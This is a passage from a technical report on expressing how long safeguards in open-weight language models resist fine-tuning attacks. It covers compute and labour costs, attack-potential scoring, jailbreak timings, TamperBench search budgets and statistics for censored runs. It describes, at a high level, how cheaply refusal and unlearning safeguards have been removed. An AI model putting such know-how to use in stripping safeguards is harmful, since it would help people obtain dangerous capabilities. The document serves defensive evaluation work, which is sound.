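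Elapsed time matters when a defender can act before the attack is finished. Suppose a cloud company can detect a hijacked account and shut it down within 24 hours. If the account can use eight GPUs, the attacker gets at most 192 GPU-hours, more than five times the 34 that one *Deep Ignorance* attack may have taken. With 64 GPUs, the limit would be 1,536. Converting a response time into a compute budget therefore requires knowing the number of GPUs.

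A delay can also be valuable if people use the time to fix something, such as software flaws that a tampered model could help to exploit. If the fix takes two weeks, a safeguard that adds 17 hours to the attack makes little difference, while one that adds a month might be enough. But an attacker who has downloaded the weights can start without anyone noticing and has no deadline. A developer who gives a safeguard's strength in hours should therefore state what response those hours allow time for, along with the type and number of GPUs.

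## Accounting for the attacker's skill and working time

A rental bill covers the hours when the chips are running, but not the attacker's work before and after. Before a run, someone has to find or write the training data and get the code to work. Afterwards, someone has to find out why a run failed, or judge whether the changed model's answers are any good. Judging can take more knowledge than the fine-tuning did. An attacker who knows no biology can see that a model has stopped refusing, but can't tell whether its answers are right. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that a model's compliance with harmful requests does not show whether its information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

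Adding this work to the bill gives

total cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour + working hours × hourly pay

Suppose a specialist spends one day on data, one on code and failed runs, and one on judging the result. At an assumed $100 an hour, these three eight-hour days cost $2,400. One *Deep Ignorance* attack may have taken 34 GPU-hours, which cost $156 at Jarvislabs' on-demand rate. The specialist's pay is therefore about 15 times the GPU rental, and at $30 an hour it would still be more than four times the rental. Even the highest rental estimate for all four attacks, $1,442, would cover less than two days of the specialist's time at $100 an hour.

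Labour makes up a smaller share of the total cost as attacks grow. Five specialists working full-time for three months put in about 2,600 hours, which cost $260,000 at the same rate. If they use $1 million of computing, their pay is only about a fifth of the total. Leaving out labour therefore distorts the budgets of small attacks most, and most published attacks on safeguards are small.

Pay is also an awkward measure of this work, because a hobbyist earns nothing for it and many specialists would refuse the job at any price. Counting hours avoids that problem but treats an expert's hour as equal to a beginner's. Certifiers of safes, smartcards and computer networks have faced the same difficulty and settled on different solutions.

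### Fifteen minutes with listed tools

The TL-15 rating for safes, issued by the American testing organisation Underwriters Laboratories (UL), certifies only that a safe can resist an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Qi and colleagues cite it as a model for claims about AI safeguards because it states these limits.

American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide*, a manufacturer's page, describes the test. Two skilled testers attack the door with tools such as grinding points, pressure devices and drills up to half an inch wide. They succeed if they open the door or make a hole of at least six square inches. UL counts only the time a tool is in use, which it calls net working time. The retailer Safe and Vault Store points out that a real burglary takes far longer, because burglars stop, change tools and react to noises.

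The rating specifies every part of a durability claim. The class of attacks A is skilled use of the listed tools, the cost c is net working time, the budget B is 15 minutes, and the threshold τ is the size of the hole. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005) also limits the TL-15 class to attacks on the door and front face, so a buyer knows that the rating does not cover the back.

Net working time suits fine-tuning less well than it suits drilling, because a burglar has to hold the drill while an attacker can leave a 17-hour run unattended. If the run needs half an hour of attention, a safeguard that makes it ten times longer may add nothing to the net working time, although it multiplies the compute rental bill by ten. A claim about a model therefore has to include both working time and compute.

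Another difference is that a burglar who has opened one safe still has to spend time on the next, while an attacker who has removed a safeguard can upload the changed weights. Everyone else then needs only the time to download them, so a figure in working hours applies to the first successful attacker and hardly anyone after that.

### The Common Criteria points

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of information technology. Evaluators who find a way to break a product score how demanding the attack is, which they call its attack potential. The manual, Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), lists five factors:

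| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for a fortnight, 4 for a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for up to two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
| Expertise | layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | unlimited access 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
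| Equipment | standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke kinds 9 |

Elapsed time includes finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. A proficient person is familiar with how such products behave, while an expert also knows the underlying algorithms and the techniques for devising new attacks. Access adds points when the attacker needs a long time with the product or many samples of it, because both raise the risk of discovery or the effort of obtaining the product.

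The evaluator adds up the points and converts the total to the attack potential needed: Basic for 0 to 9, Enhanced-Basic for 10 to 13, Moderate for 14 to 19, High for 20 to 24, and Beyond High from 25. If an attack worth 21 points succeeds, the product counts as resistant only to attackers with at most Moderate potential.

Smartcard evaluators use a variant in which they score identifying an attack separately from exploiting it, for example once somebody has published a script, and then add the two scores (Joint Interpretation Library, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices*, 2020). Separate scores would be useful for open-weight models, where devising an attack may take weeks and repeating it an afternoon, but adding them hides that difference.

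### Scoring a fine-tuning attack

The table below applies the general Common Criteria points to the 15-step attack by Łucki and colleagues on the unlearning method RMU. It is an illustration, not an official rating.

| Factor | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 | 1 | 4 | Guess: the run is short, but the time spent devising it is unknown |
| Expertise | 0 | 3 | 6 | Guess: depends on whether the attacker follows published instructions |
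| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 | 0 | Firm: the weights and the method are public |
| Window of opportunity | 0 | 0 | 0 | Firm: the attacker has a private copy |
| Equipment | 0 | 0 | 4 | Partly a guess: a rented chip is probably standard |
| Total | 0 | 4 | 14 | |

The same attack is rated Basic in the first two columns and Moderate in the third. Only two of the five factors can be scored with confidence, and both are zero, as they will be for nearly any open-weight model with a published defence. The total therefore depends entirely on the three factors that are hardest to judge.

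With the other factors at zero, an attack that needs an expert (6 points) and specialised equipment (4) reaches the 20 points for High only if it also takes more than two months (10). A developer could raise the score more easily by keeping the design of the defence secret, since restricted knowledge is worth 3 points and critical knowledge 11, but the weights would be no harder to change once the secret got out.

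In the equipment row for smartcards, standard equipment costs less than €10,000 and bespoke equipment more than €200,000, according to *Attack Expert Sub-TF and Certification at GlobalPlatform* (O'Donoghue, 2026), slides by the chair of an expert group at an industry body for secure chips. By these limits, a server with eight H200s is bespoke if the attacker buys it for $350,000 but standard if the attacker rents it for a day. The limits are also too coarse to replace a compute budget, because attacks that cost $30 and $3,000 in rent get the same score.

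### What the points leave to convention

Adding points assumes that the factors trade off at fixed rates. An attack that takes an expert one week scores 7 (6 + 1), as does one that takes a proficient person one month (3 + 4). An experiment could test whether an expert works about four times as fast as a proficient person, at least for fine-tuning, but the points do not come from experiments. The manual says that the values are "not mathematically proven" and that evaluators may need to adjust them to the technology.

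Even the manual's own worked example is slightly inconsistent. It describes an attacker who guesses a four-digit password at a terminal, which takes about 42 hours on average. The manual gives this attack 1 point in total, but the time alone is worth 1 point, and the access, which it describes as easy, is worth another. It then calls the total too low for any rating, although its table rates totals from 0 to 9 as Basic. Neither error matters here, but they suggest that two evaluators could score a less familiar attack quite differently.

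Attacks in several parts are even harder to score. O'Donoghue describes a break-in to the protected area of a phone's processor that exploited four weaknesses, each worth 6 to 8 points for identification on the smartcard scale. Adding the points gives 24 to 32, a range that runs from Enhanced-Basic to High. Counting only the hardest weakness gives at most 8, too few for any rating. He says that the smartcard method doesn't really consider such attacks, and that people use it outside its intended purpose because there are few accepted alternatives. It would be just as unclear whether to add the points or count only the hardest part for an attack that combines fine-tuning with documents in the prompt, like the one that defeated the defences in *Deep Ignorance*.

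For these reasons, publishing the separate entries is more useful than publishing only a total. "One expert, two weeks, rented chips" is more informative than "8 points", and readers who disagree with the weights can apply their own.

### RAND's five attacker classes

Instead of scoring an attack, an evaluator can describe the attacker. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, did this in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report on how AI companies can protect unreleased models from theft. Its five classes, called operational capacities (OC), also appear in a follow-up by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*:

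| Class | People | Time | Budget up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 |
| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from various professions | One year | $10 million |
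| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion |

The classes also differ in infrastructure and, at the top, in state support. Insiders are in OC3 despite having much less money, because they already have access and defending against them takes a similar investment.

These descriptions list people, time and money separately, so nobody has to put a dollar value on expertise. The example at the start of this section, with one specialist, three days and $156 of computing, fits within OC1 on time and money. If the budget has to cover the specialist's pay, however, the total is $2,556 and the attack belongs in OC2. The definitions give a "total budget" for each operation but don't specify whether it includes salaries, so a developer who uses the classes needs to decide.

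The borrowed classes need other changes too. The skills they list are in information security, gathering intelligence from people, and physical operations. An attacker who has downloaded a model needs none of these, but does need to know how to train one. The upper classes are also uninformative for small models. All the pretraining for *Deep Ignorance* cost $476,000, so an OC3 group with the right skills and data could train such a model itself. But for a frontier model, even the OC4 budget might pay for only a fraction of the original training.

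In their study of gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues assume an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, which is at or above the OC3 limit, but they don't state how many people the attacker has or how many months are available. A class description would add both. Team size matters because ten people can try many more ideas than one person with the same chips.

RAND's researchers built the framework from interviews with 32 experts in security and AI. The experts rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible each of 38 ways of stealing weights would be for each class. Some gave only ranges or comments, so the published ratings show what the report calls a "center of mass" of opinion rather than true averages. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two highest classes. Durability claims for ordinary attackers are therefore better supported than claims about states, at least if judgements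 about tampering follow the same pattern.

RAND also notes that states reuse their tools, so one more operation costs far less than building the capability and carrying out the attack. The same applies to fine-tuning. A group with working training code and a good dataset might spend three days on its first model and three hours on its tenth. A working-time budget therefore means little unless the tester says whether it covers a first model or a later one.

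### Expert hours in tests of AI safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute already measures safeguards by how long its experts take to defeat them. Most of its figures are for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. Unlike tampering, jailbreaking doesn't change the model's weights, but expert time would work as a unit for both.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long an expert took to find a universal jailbreak in each of two systems released six months apart. A universal jailbreak works across many harmful requests, in this case about biology. The search took 10 minutes on the earlier system and more than 7 hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack on the later system.

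The figures vary as much between subjects as between systems. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Davies, who leads the institute's red team, reported 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. He also reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. The most recent figure is from May 2026, when his team took about six hours to get the newest ChatGPT to give hacking tips, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The system and subject differed from those in the 7-hour test, so the shorter time doesn't show that safeguards had weakened.

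Six hours is also ambiguous, since it could mean six expert hours if one person did the work or thirty if five people worked in parallel throughout. Testers can avoid this by reporting person-hours, along with the number of people, because some work can't be split.

A successful attack in 7 hours is a break point, which means that the fastest capable attacker needs 7 hours or less. The time could be much shorter, since another expert might have found the same jailbreak in two hours, or a different one in twenty minutes. The relevant number for a durability claim is the shortest time among several testers working separately, because a single tester's result doesn't show how much times vary between testers.

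*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the non-profit FAR.AI, ranks leading models by the estimated dollar cost of a reliable jailbreak for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Costs differed more than a hundredfold among the four models tested. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers searched up to an estimated cost of $14,000 and found no universal jailbreak. Using dollars makes it easy to combine people's work and computing in one total, but it requires setting a price for an expert's hour.

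### When someone publishes the attack

The 10-minute and 7-hour figures measure different kinds of work. The expert who needed 10 minutes found and exploited a weakness that was already public, while the one who needed 7 hours had to develop a new jailbreak. If someone published that jailbreak and the developer left the system unchanged, the next attacker might also need 10 minutes.

Published tools permanently lower the skill needed to attack open-weight models, whereas developers of closed systems can respond with a fix. In the illustration above, a working script would reduce the scores for expertise and elapsed time to zero. A safeguard that had scored 14 could drop to 4, or to 0 if the chips count as standard equipment, even though the model's weights had not changed. Common Criteria acknowledges that freely distributed tools can let people with little expertise carry out attacks that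 once needed an expert.

In *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, Ruiz Gualda (2009) argued that evaluators fall behind such developments. Under the manual, evaluators working at the lower levels of assurance were not expected to know specific conference papers or university theses, although attackers could read both. The 2022 edition keeps this rule. He thought laboratories would find it hardest to keep up where attackers have free access to a product and to knowledge about it, as they do with open-weight models. Researchers publish most fine-tuning attacks in conference papers and preprints, so an evaluator who skipped them would miss most of what an attacker could use.

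An expertise rating therefore needs a date, as a rental price does. Step and FLOP counts can also go out of date when someone finds a more efficient attack. A script that only packages a known attack doesn't change those counts, but it can cut the working time from days to minutes. For a safeguard that has to last for years, it is more cautious to assume that somebody will publish such a script.

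### AI agents as labour

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task in many steps, for example by writing code, running it and correcting the errors. If agents can do the work around a fine-tuning run, part of the attacker's labour becomes a bill for model use:

labour cost = human hours × hourly pay + agent tokens × price per token

The certification field has only begun to consider how agentic AI affects the time an attack takes. O'Donoghue's slides from May 2026 list agentic AI as a "new topic" among the factors that determine this time, without assigning it any points.

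The assumption that a human does the attacker's work has weakened quickly. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, the best models in late 2023 completed fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour. By mid-2025, the best models completed over 40%, and agents have improved a great deal since. But these were general software tasks, and an agent that writes good code may still choose poor training data or misjudge the result.

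The number of attempts an attacker needs also depends on whether someone checks the agent's work. Suppose a job consists of five such tasks, and an agent succeeds at each 40% of the time. Without checking, it completes all five in about 1% of runs. If someone can recognise each failure and order another try, each task takes 2.5 attempts on average and the whole job takes 12.5. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is optimistic because an agent that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. Even so, a person who can judge the output may contribute more than their few hours of work suggest.

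Suppose that, in the earlier example, $50 of model use and three hours of supervision replace the specialist's 24 hours. At $100 an hour, the work costs $350 instead of $2,400, and the attack costs $506 including rent. Supervision still accounts for more than half of that total. Without it, the attack would cost $206, of which $156 is rent. Compute would then be the largest cost again, and a budget in GPU-hours would leave out less than it does today.

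## Counting failed runs and the search for settings

When researchers report that a 500-step attack removed a safeguard, the figure normally covers only the run that worked. They may have made dozens of other runs first, some with a poor learning rate and some that failed by bad luck. The search budget covers all of those earlier runs, including the tests they ran on the model after each one.

Descriptions of defences also leave out exploratory runs. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), a paper on image protection in open-weight image generators, reports about 35 hours for one stage of training and 36 for another, both on a single GPU. These figures exclude earlier exploratory runs.

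### Retrying an attack that sometimes works

Suppose that each run of an attack costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The attacker pays c for the first run and, with probability 1 − p, has to start again. The expected cost E of reaching the first success therefore satisfies E = c + (1 − p)E, which gives

E = c / p

The chance that at least one of n runs succeeds is

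1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each run succeeds with probability p = 0.2, the attacker needs five runs on average, but five runs produce at least one success only 67% of the time. Ten runs raise this to 89% and eleven to 91%, so an attacker who wants 90% confidence should budget for eleven. If a run costs $156, as one *Deep Ignorance* attack may have, the attacker would spend $780 on average and need a budget of $1,716 for 90% confidence.

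An attacker who can recognise a failing run early needs a smaller budget. If each run succeeds with probability p = 0.2, four runs fail on average before one succeeds. Stopping each failing run a tenth of the way through reduces the average total from 5c to 1.4c, where c is the budget for one full run.

By the same arithmetic, a few failed attacks prove little about a safeguard. An attack that works 45% of the time will fail five times in a row in about one case in 20, so five straight failures rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 45%. Ruling out a rate of 20% takes 14 failures in a row. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, which was enough to show that TAR could fail but would not have been enough to show that it was reliable, even if all five runs had failed.

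### Runs that fail for the same reason

These formulas assume that the runs are independent. Runs that differ only in the order of the training examples may be nearly independent, but they share data, code and settings, and a flaw in any of these affects all of them. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on how well unlearning withstands retraining, compares five optimiser settings and finds that three "fail to constitute an attack at all". All five used the same learning rate, so some of the three might have worked at another. Repeating those three with only a new random seed would probably have failed again.

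Suppose that half of all attackers have a sound set-up, with which each run succeeds 40% of the time, and the other half have a flawed one that never works. The average success rate is still 20%. But the chance that an attacker succeeds within eleven runs is now

0.5 × (1 − 0.6¹¹) ≈ 50%

instead of 91%. More runs would hardly raise it, because the remaining attackers need to fix their set-up, not repeat it. The formula c/p is valid only if p describes a single set-up.

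This matters even more for developers who test their own safeguards. If a script is faulty, a hundred failed runs provide little more evidence than one.

### The best result after a number of trials

Attackers usually change the settings between runs and keep the best result. In 2019, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that language researchers report the expected best result as a function of the number of trials. Each trial is one training run with randomly chosen settings. Given the results of N trials, their estimate for the best of n is

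E(best of n) = Σ v × [F(v)ⁿ − G(v)ⁿ]

where the sum runs over the different scores v, F(v) is the share of results at or below v, and G(v) is the share below v. The bracket is the estimated probability that the best of n results equals v.

Suppose five trials of an attack produce harmfulness scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8. The table compares the formula with a simple average over every group of n different trials.

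| Trials (n) | Formula | Average over groups of different trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.80 |

The formula gives lower values because it allows the same trial to be drawn twice and the best one to be missed. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) showed in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that its estimates tend to be too low, and derived an unbiased alternative. When the score measures harm, an estimate that is too low makes the safeguard look stronger than it is.

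Such a curve is useful because a ranking can depend on the number of trials. In one example in *Show Your Work*, a simple classifier beat a neural network in searches of fewer than ten trials and lost to it in longer ones. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) found similar reversals among jailbreaks as the number of calls to the target model grew. The ranking of two defences could also reverse between five trials and forty.

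Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, found that single-line estimates of these curves can contradict each other when they rest on too few trials, and they developed exact confidence bands. These bands can be very wide. In an example with 48 trials from *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (2025), bands that assume nothing about the distribution of scores became uninformative after 8 trials, while bands based on a model of how scores behave near the best settings extended beyond 48.

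Some tests of safeguards involve no search for attack settings. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) applies one attack to every unlearned model, with a learning rate at the low end of the usual range. The paper acknowledges that a stronger attack would recover more from each model, and it claims only to rank the models at a fixed budget. A search might also change the ranking, since some models may resist attacks better at low learning rates than at high ones.

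### TamperBench's 40 trials

TamperBench, which Hossain and colleagues released in February 2026 and published at the KDD conference later that year, probably has the most thorough search for attack settings of any published test of safeguards. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models, some with added defences. Eight of the attacks fine-tune the model, two of them on harmless text. The ninth leaves the weights unchanged and optimises the model's internal representation of the prompt.

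For each model and each fine-tuning attack, the team used a program called Optuna to run 40 trials with different learning rates, numbers of steps and other settings. After each trial, they scored the model's answers to harmful requests with StrongREJECT, which gives 0 for a refusal and up to 1 for a specific and convincing answer. They reported the most harmful trial within the 10% limit on lost MMLU-Pro accuracy. They did not search for settings for the ninth attack because each run was too expensive.

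Every model had at least one attack that made it highly harmful while it stayed useful. In the February version, each of the 21 models had a highest score close to 0.7 or above. But these tests measured refusal and did not include models that lack dangerous knowledge, such as those in *Deep Ignorance*.

One defence illustrates the difference between the compute used to search for a successful attack and the compute used in the successful run alone. It trains a model to represent harmful prompts in similar ways, so that it can't give detailed answers to them. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it lowered the average score over the malicious attacks by 0.25 but the highest score by only 0.01. An attacker who picked one kind of attack at random would probably do worse than before, while one who tried them all would do almost as well. Hossain and colleagues report the average partly because it reflects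 how much compute an attacker may use before finding a combination that works.

Choosing the best of 40 trials also favours lucky ones. The February version measured general ability on only 140 questions. For a model that gets 44% of them right, the sampling error is about 4 percentage points, roughly the size of a 10% relative loss, so a trial that did slightly too much damage could pass by chance. Retesting the winning model on more questions would check for this and take little compute.

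The formula from *Show Your Work* does not apply to these trials, because Optuna uses earlier results to choose later settings. A tester can instead plot the best score so far against the number of trials, ideally for several separate searches. Hossain and colleagues plotted individual scores by trial number in three searches of 70 trials on one model. Raising the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 brought a clear gain, but allowing two more optimisers did not, so readers need to know what a search varied to interpret its trial count.

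### How many steps the search took

In the KDD version, a single run can take up to 1,024 steps, so the upper bound for one search is

40 × 1,024 = 40,960 steps

This is 40 times the figure for the longest run. The real total was probably lower, since the Optuna search could also use 16, 64, 128, 256 or 512 steps. If all six lengths were used equally often, the average would be 333 steps and the total about 13,300.

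The published settings also specify one epoch, which seems to conflict with the step limit. The dataset has 1,350 examples and each GPU handles 16 at a time, so one epoch on a single GPU takes 85 steps. TamperBench uses a Hugging Face training program. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, a positive step limit overrides the number of epochs, and the program repeats the data until it reaches the limit. The step limit should therefore end each run, unless TamperBench's own code changes this. If the epoch setting ended the runs instead, four of the six lengths would produce the same 85-step run, and the search would take at most 3,400 steps.

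Hossain and colleagues' example code for new users sets the step limit to −1, which turns it off, so the epoch setting determines how long training runs. Someone who copies this code could run a much shorter attack than the longest ones in the benchmark.

On one GPU, the longest run processes 16,384 examples, which is about 12 passes through the data. On four, it processes 65,536.

A total of 40,960 steps should not be quoted without the number and length of the runs, because a safeguard could survive many short runs but fail a few long ones, or the reverse. This total comes from forty short runs, which test whether any of many settings breaks a safeguard quickly. The four long runs on each *Deep Ignorance* model add up to almost the same number, 40,000 steps, but they test whether prolonged training with a few settings gradually breaks it.

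Part of the search may also be unnecessary. Google's *Determine the number of steps for each training run* recommends training every trial for the same number of steps and choosing the best saved version afterwards, rather than searching over run length. Running TamperBench's six lengths separately takes 2,000 steps, while one run of 1,024 steps passes through all six. The results differ if the learning rate falls during the run, because a long run still has a high rate at step 64, where a 64-step run ends. Dahlgren and Muhamed already collect the measurements needed to compare run lengths this way, because they test the model throughout each attack.

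### The same defence under two budgets

Hossain and colleagues also tested defences against a deliberately weak attack of 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training data was harmful. One defence, Booster, trains a model so that it learns as little as possible from a single step of harmful fine-tuning. On Qwen3-8B, Booster cut harmfulness after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07, but no defence they tested withstood the full attack.

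With batches of 16, the weak attack uses 1,024 examples, of which about 20 are harmful. The full search gives the attacker 40 attempts, which can run for up to 16 times as many steps and use a higher share of harmful data. Booster breaks somewhere between these two budgets, but it is unclear from this comparison whether the extra steps, the extra harmful data or the search itself defeated it.

The search in the weak test favoured the defender. The team tried 30 combinations of settings for Booster and scored each one against the attack settings that had worked best on the undefended model. An attacker who searched again after seeing the defended model might well get more than 0.07. The result is still useful evidence about a customer whose fine-tuning data happens to contain a few harmful examples, since that customer isn't searching for better attack settings.

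### What to charge to the attacker

The search budget should include evaluation because an attacker can't choose between trials without it. Suppose each evaluation generates 450 answers of 500 tokens. At 2 FLOPs per parameter per token, this adds 37% to the compute for a 64-step LoRA run with batches of 16 and examples of 300 tokens. For a 16-step run, the evaluation takes more compute than the training. Researchers need precise scores to compare models, but an attacker may be able to reject a bad run after reading ten answers. Counting the full research evaluation would therefore overstate the budget needed to remove the safeguard.

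Attackers may also search for settings on a smaller model. Forty trials on a model a tenth of the size take about as much compute as four full-size runs, so the total, including the final full-size run, is equivalent to five runs instead of 40. This works only if settings that are good for the small model are also good for the large one. A defence can prevent that by changing which settings work, and trials on a small model without the defence would not show the change. A tester should use the lower figure only after checking that the settings transfer.

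Attackers can find published settings with almost no effort. Hossain and colleagues supply ready-made configurations with TamperBench so that others can repeat standard tests. How much knowing good settings helps an attacker depends on the defence. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested an attack that changes the weights without any training and has 96 possible configurations. Against the SEAM defence, a randomly chosen configuration got harmful answers to 4% of requests on one benchmark, while the configuration that had performed best on separate prompts got harmful answers to 58%. Against TAR, the corresponding figures were 5% and 6%.

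With all 96 configurations, the success rates rose to 73% for SEAM and 26% for TAR. However, Kuo and colleagues counted a request as successful if any of the 96 altered models answered it. An attacker would have to keep all those models, or recreate them, to get the same result.

### First and repeat attackers

The person who finds working settings needs a different budget from the people who reuse them. The table gives rough figures for one TamperBench fine-tuning attack on one model.

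| | First attacker | Repeat attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40 | 1 |
| Steps, at most | 40,960 | 1,024 |
| Examples on one GPU, at most | 655,360 | 16,384 |
| A100-hours | about 16 | about 0.4 |
| Rent at $1.475 per hour | about $24 | about $0.60 |

The hours are an estimate. In the February version, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ninth attack takes about 3 A100-hours per model, and in the KDD version they say it takes seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack. If the ninth attack still takes 3 hours, a fine-tuning trial takes about 24 minutes. In the February version, which had shorter runs and less data for some attacks, they estimated that an entire 40-trial search takes about 3 hours, or $4.

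An attacker who searched all eight fine-tuning attacks would make 320 runs, with at most 327,680 steps and about $190 in rent. This is the fairer figure to compare with each model's highest score, because that score is the best result from all the attacks. Neither rent figure includes the attacker's working time, which could easily cost more.

The repeat attacker's single run may also fail. The winning trial was the best of 40, so its settings may do worse with a different random seed. This does not affect the first attacker, who keeps the altered weights from the winning trial. An attacker who applies the settings to another copy or a similar model needs 1/p runs on average, where p is the settings' success rate. If they work four times out of five, the average is 1.25 runs and the rent about 75 cents. Testers can estimate p by repeating the winning trial with several new seeds, which adds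 little to the cost of a 40-trial search.

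## Writing a durability statement that can be compared across papers

The table below compares the units for an attack with fixed training text. For example, changing the batch size does not change the number of tokens, because the text is the same.

| Unit | Unchanged by | Distorted by | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | Model size, hardware, prices | Batch size, example length | How do two models compare under the same attack? |
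| Examples | Batch size, model size, hardware, prices | Example length, repeats | How many items does the model train on? |
| Tokens processed | Batch size, model size, hardware, prices | Tokeniser, padding, repeats | How much text does the model train on? |
| Unique tokens on the restricted subject | All of these, and the number of passes | Quality of the text | How much text does the attacker have to find or write? |
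| FLOPs | Batch size, hardware, prices | Counting conventions | How much computation does the attack take? |
| Share of original compute | Batch size, model size, hardware, prices | Length of the original training | How close is the attack to training a new model? |
| GPU-hours | Prices, number of GPUs | Type of chip, utilisation | How much machine time does the attacker need? |
| Dollars | Number of GPUs | Date, provider, contract | Who can afford the attack? |
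| Elapsed time | Prices | Number of GPUs | Can anyone respond before the attack is finished? |
| Working hours | Model size, prices | Skill, published tools, AI agents | How much skilled work does the attack take? |

Skill directly affects only the last row. A run uses the same number of tokens whoever starts it, though a less skilled attacker may need more runs. The learning rate affects none of these figures, so a claim has to include it separately.

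### Lower bounds and break points

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a definition that makes the meaning of a test result precise. The recovery time of a model θ under an attack a is the first step at which the expected loss on the attacker's data falls to a set level ε:

T(θ, a) = the smallest t for which E[loss after t steps] ≤ ε

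If the loss never falls that far, T is infinite. For a class of attacks A, the recovery time T(θ, A) is that of the fastest attack in the class. The definition also works with an accuracy threshold instead of a loss threshold.

A test of one attack produces either a tested-up-to figure or a break point. If the safeguard still holds when testing stops at 10,000 steps, the tested-up-to figure is 10,000 steps, and T(θ, a) is greater than 10,000. If the safeguard has failed by step 150, the break point is 150 steps, and T(θ, a) is at most 150.

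A break point is stronger evidence about a whole class of attacks than a tested-up-to figure. T(θ, A) is the recovery time of the fastest attack in the class, so one success at step 150 means that T(θ, A) is at most 150, and no later test can raise that bound. A tested-up-to figure of 10,000 is a lower bound only for the attacks that the testers ran, because an attack they did not try may be faster.

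The term "lower bound" can also refer to harm. O'Brien and colleagues write that adversarial tests like theirs give only a lower bound on worst-case behaviour, because a better attack might elicit more harmful behaviour from the model. That is a warning about the safeguard, whereas a lower bound on the number of steps sounds favourable to it. A durability statement should therefore name the quantity it bounds.

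*Deep Ignorance* compares earlier attacks only by the length of each run. This can't rank the safeguards, because it doesn't separate runs that broke a safeguard from runs that the safeguard withstood. With inequality signs added to show the difference, the entry for *Deep Ignorance* is "> 10,000 steps", and the entry for Łucki and colleagues, who broke the safeguards they attacked, is "≤ 3,000 steps".

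### Unbroken runs as censored data

Medical researchers have the same problem when a patient is still alive at the end of a study. They might know that the patient survived for at least five years, but not how much longer the patient will live. Statisticians call such an observation censored, and survival analysis is the set of methods for using censored observations without treating them as complete.

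Suppose a tester runs an attack five times with different random seeds and plans to stop each run at 1,000 steps. The safeguard fails in three runs, at steps 300, 500 and 800. In the fourth run, it still holds at step 1,000. The fifth run crashes at step 400 with the safeguard intact.

Counting the two unbroken runs as failures at 400 and 1,000 steps gives an average break point of 600, which is too low because both would have lasted longer. Leaving them out gives 533, which is even lower. The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which multiplies the shares of runs that survive each failure:

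S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over all failure times up to t

Here n is the number of runs still going just before a failure time, and d is the number that fail at it.

| Step | Runs still going (n) | Failures (d) | Estimated share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5 | 1 | 80% |
| 500 | 3 | 1 | 53% |
| 800 | 2 | 1 | 27% |

The safeguard survives beyond 500 steps in an estimated 53% of runs. Counting the crash as a safeguard failure would have given 40%. The method assumes that a run's early end is unrelated to how the attack was going. A tester who abandons attacks that look hopeless removes the runs in which the safeguard was doing best, which makes the estimate too low.

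The earliest failure, at step 300, matters most for the durability claim. The estimated curve is more useful for working out how many attempts an attacker would need. If all five runs had held, the curve would stay at 100% up to step 1,000 and give no information about later steps.

### What the statement has to specify

A complete durability statement has eleven parts:

- The exact checkpoint, meaning the particular saved version of the weights. One name can cover several versions. Tamirisa and colleagues discovered that a dataset they had used to preserve TAR's general abilities contained a lot of restricted material. They cleaned it and trained new models, so results for the first release don't automatically apply to the second.
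- The class of attacks, including anything the attacker does to the model before the first step. Rosati and colleagues count only the steps after such preparation, and point out that a claim about compute has to add its cost.
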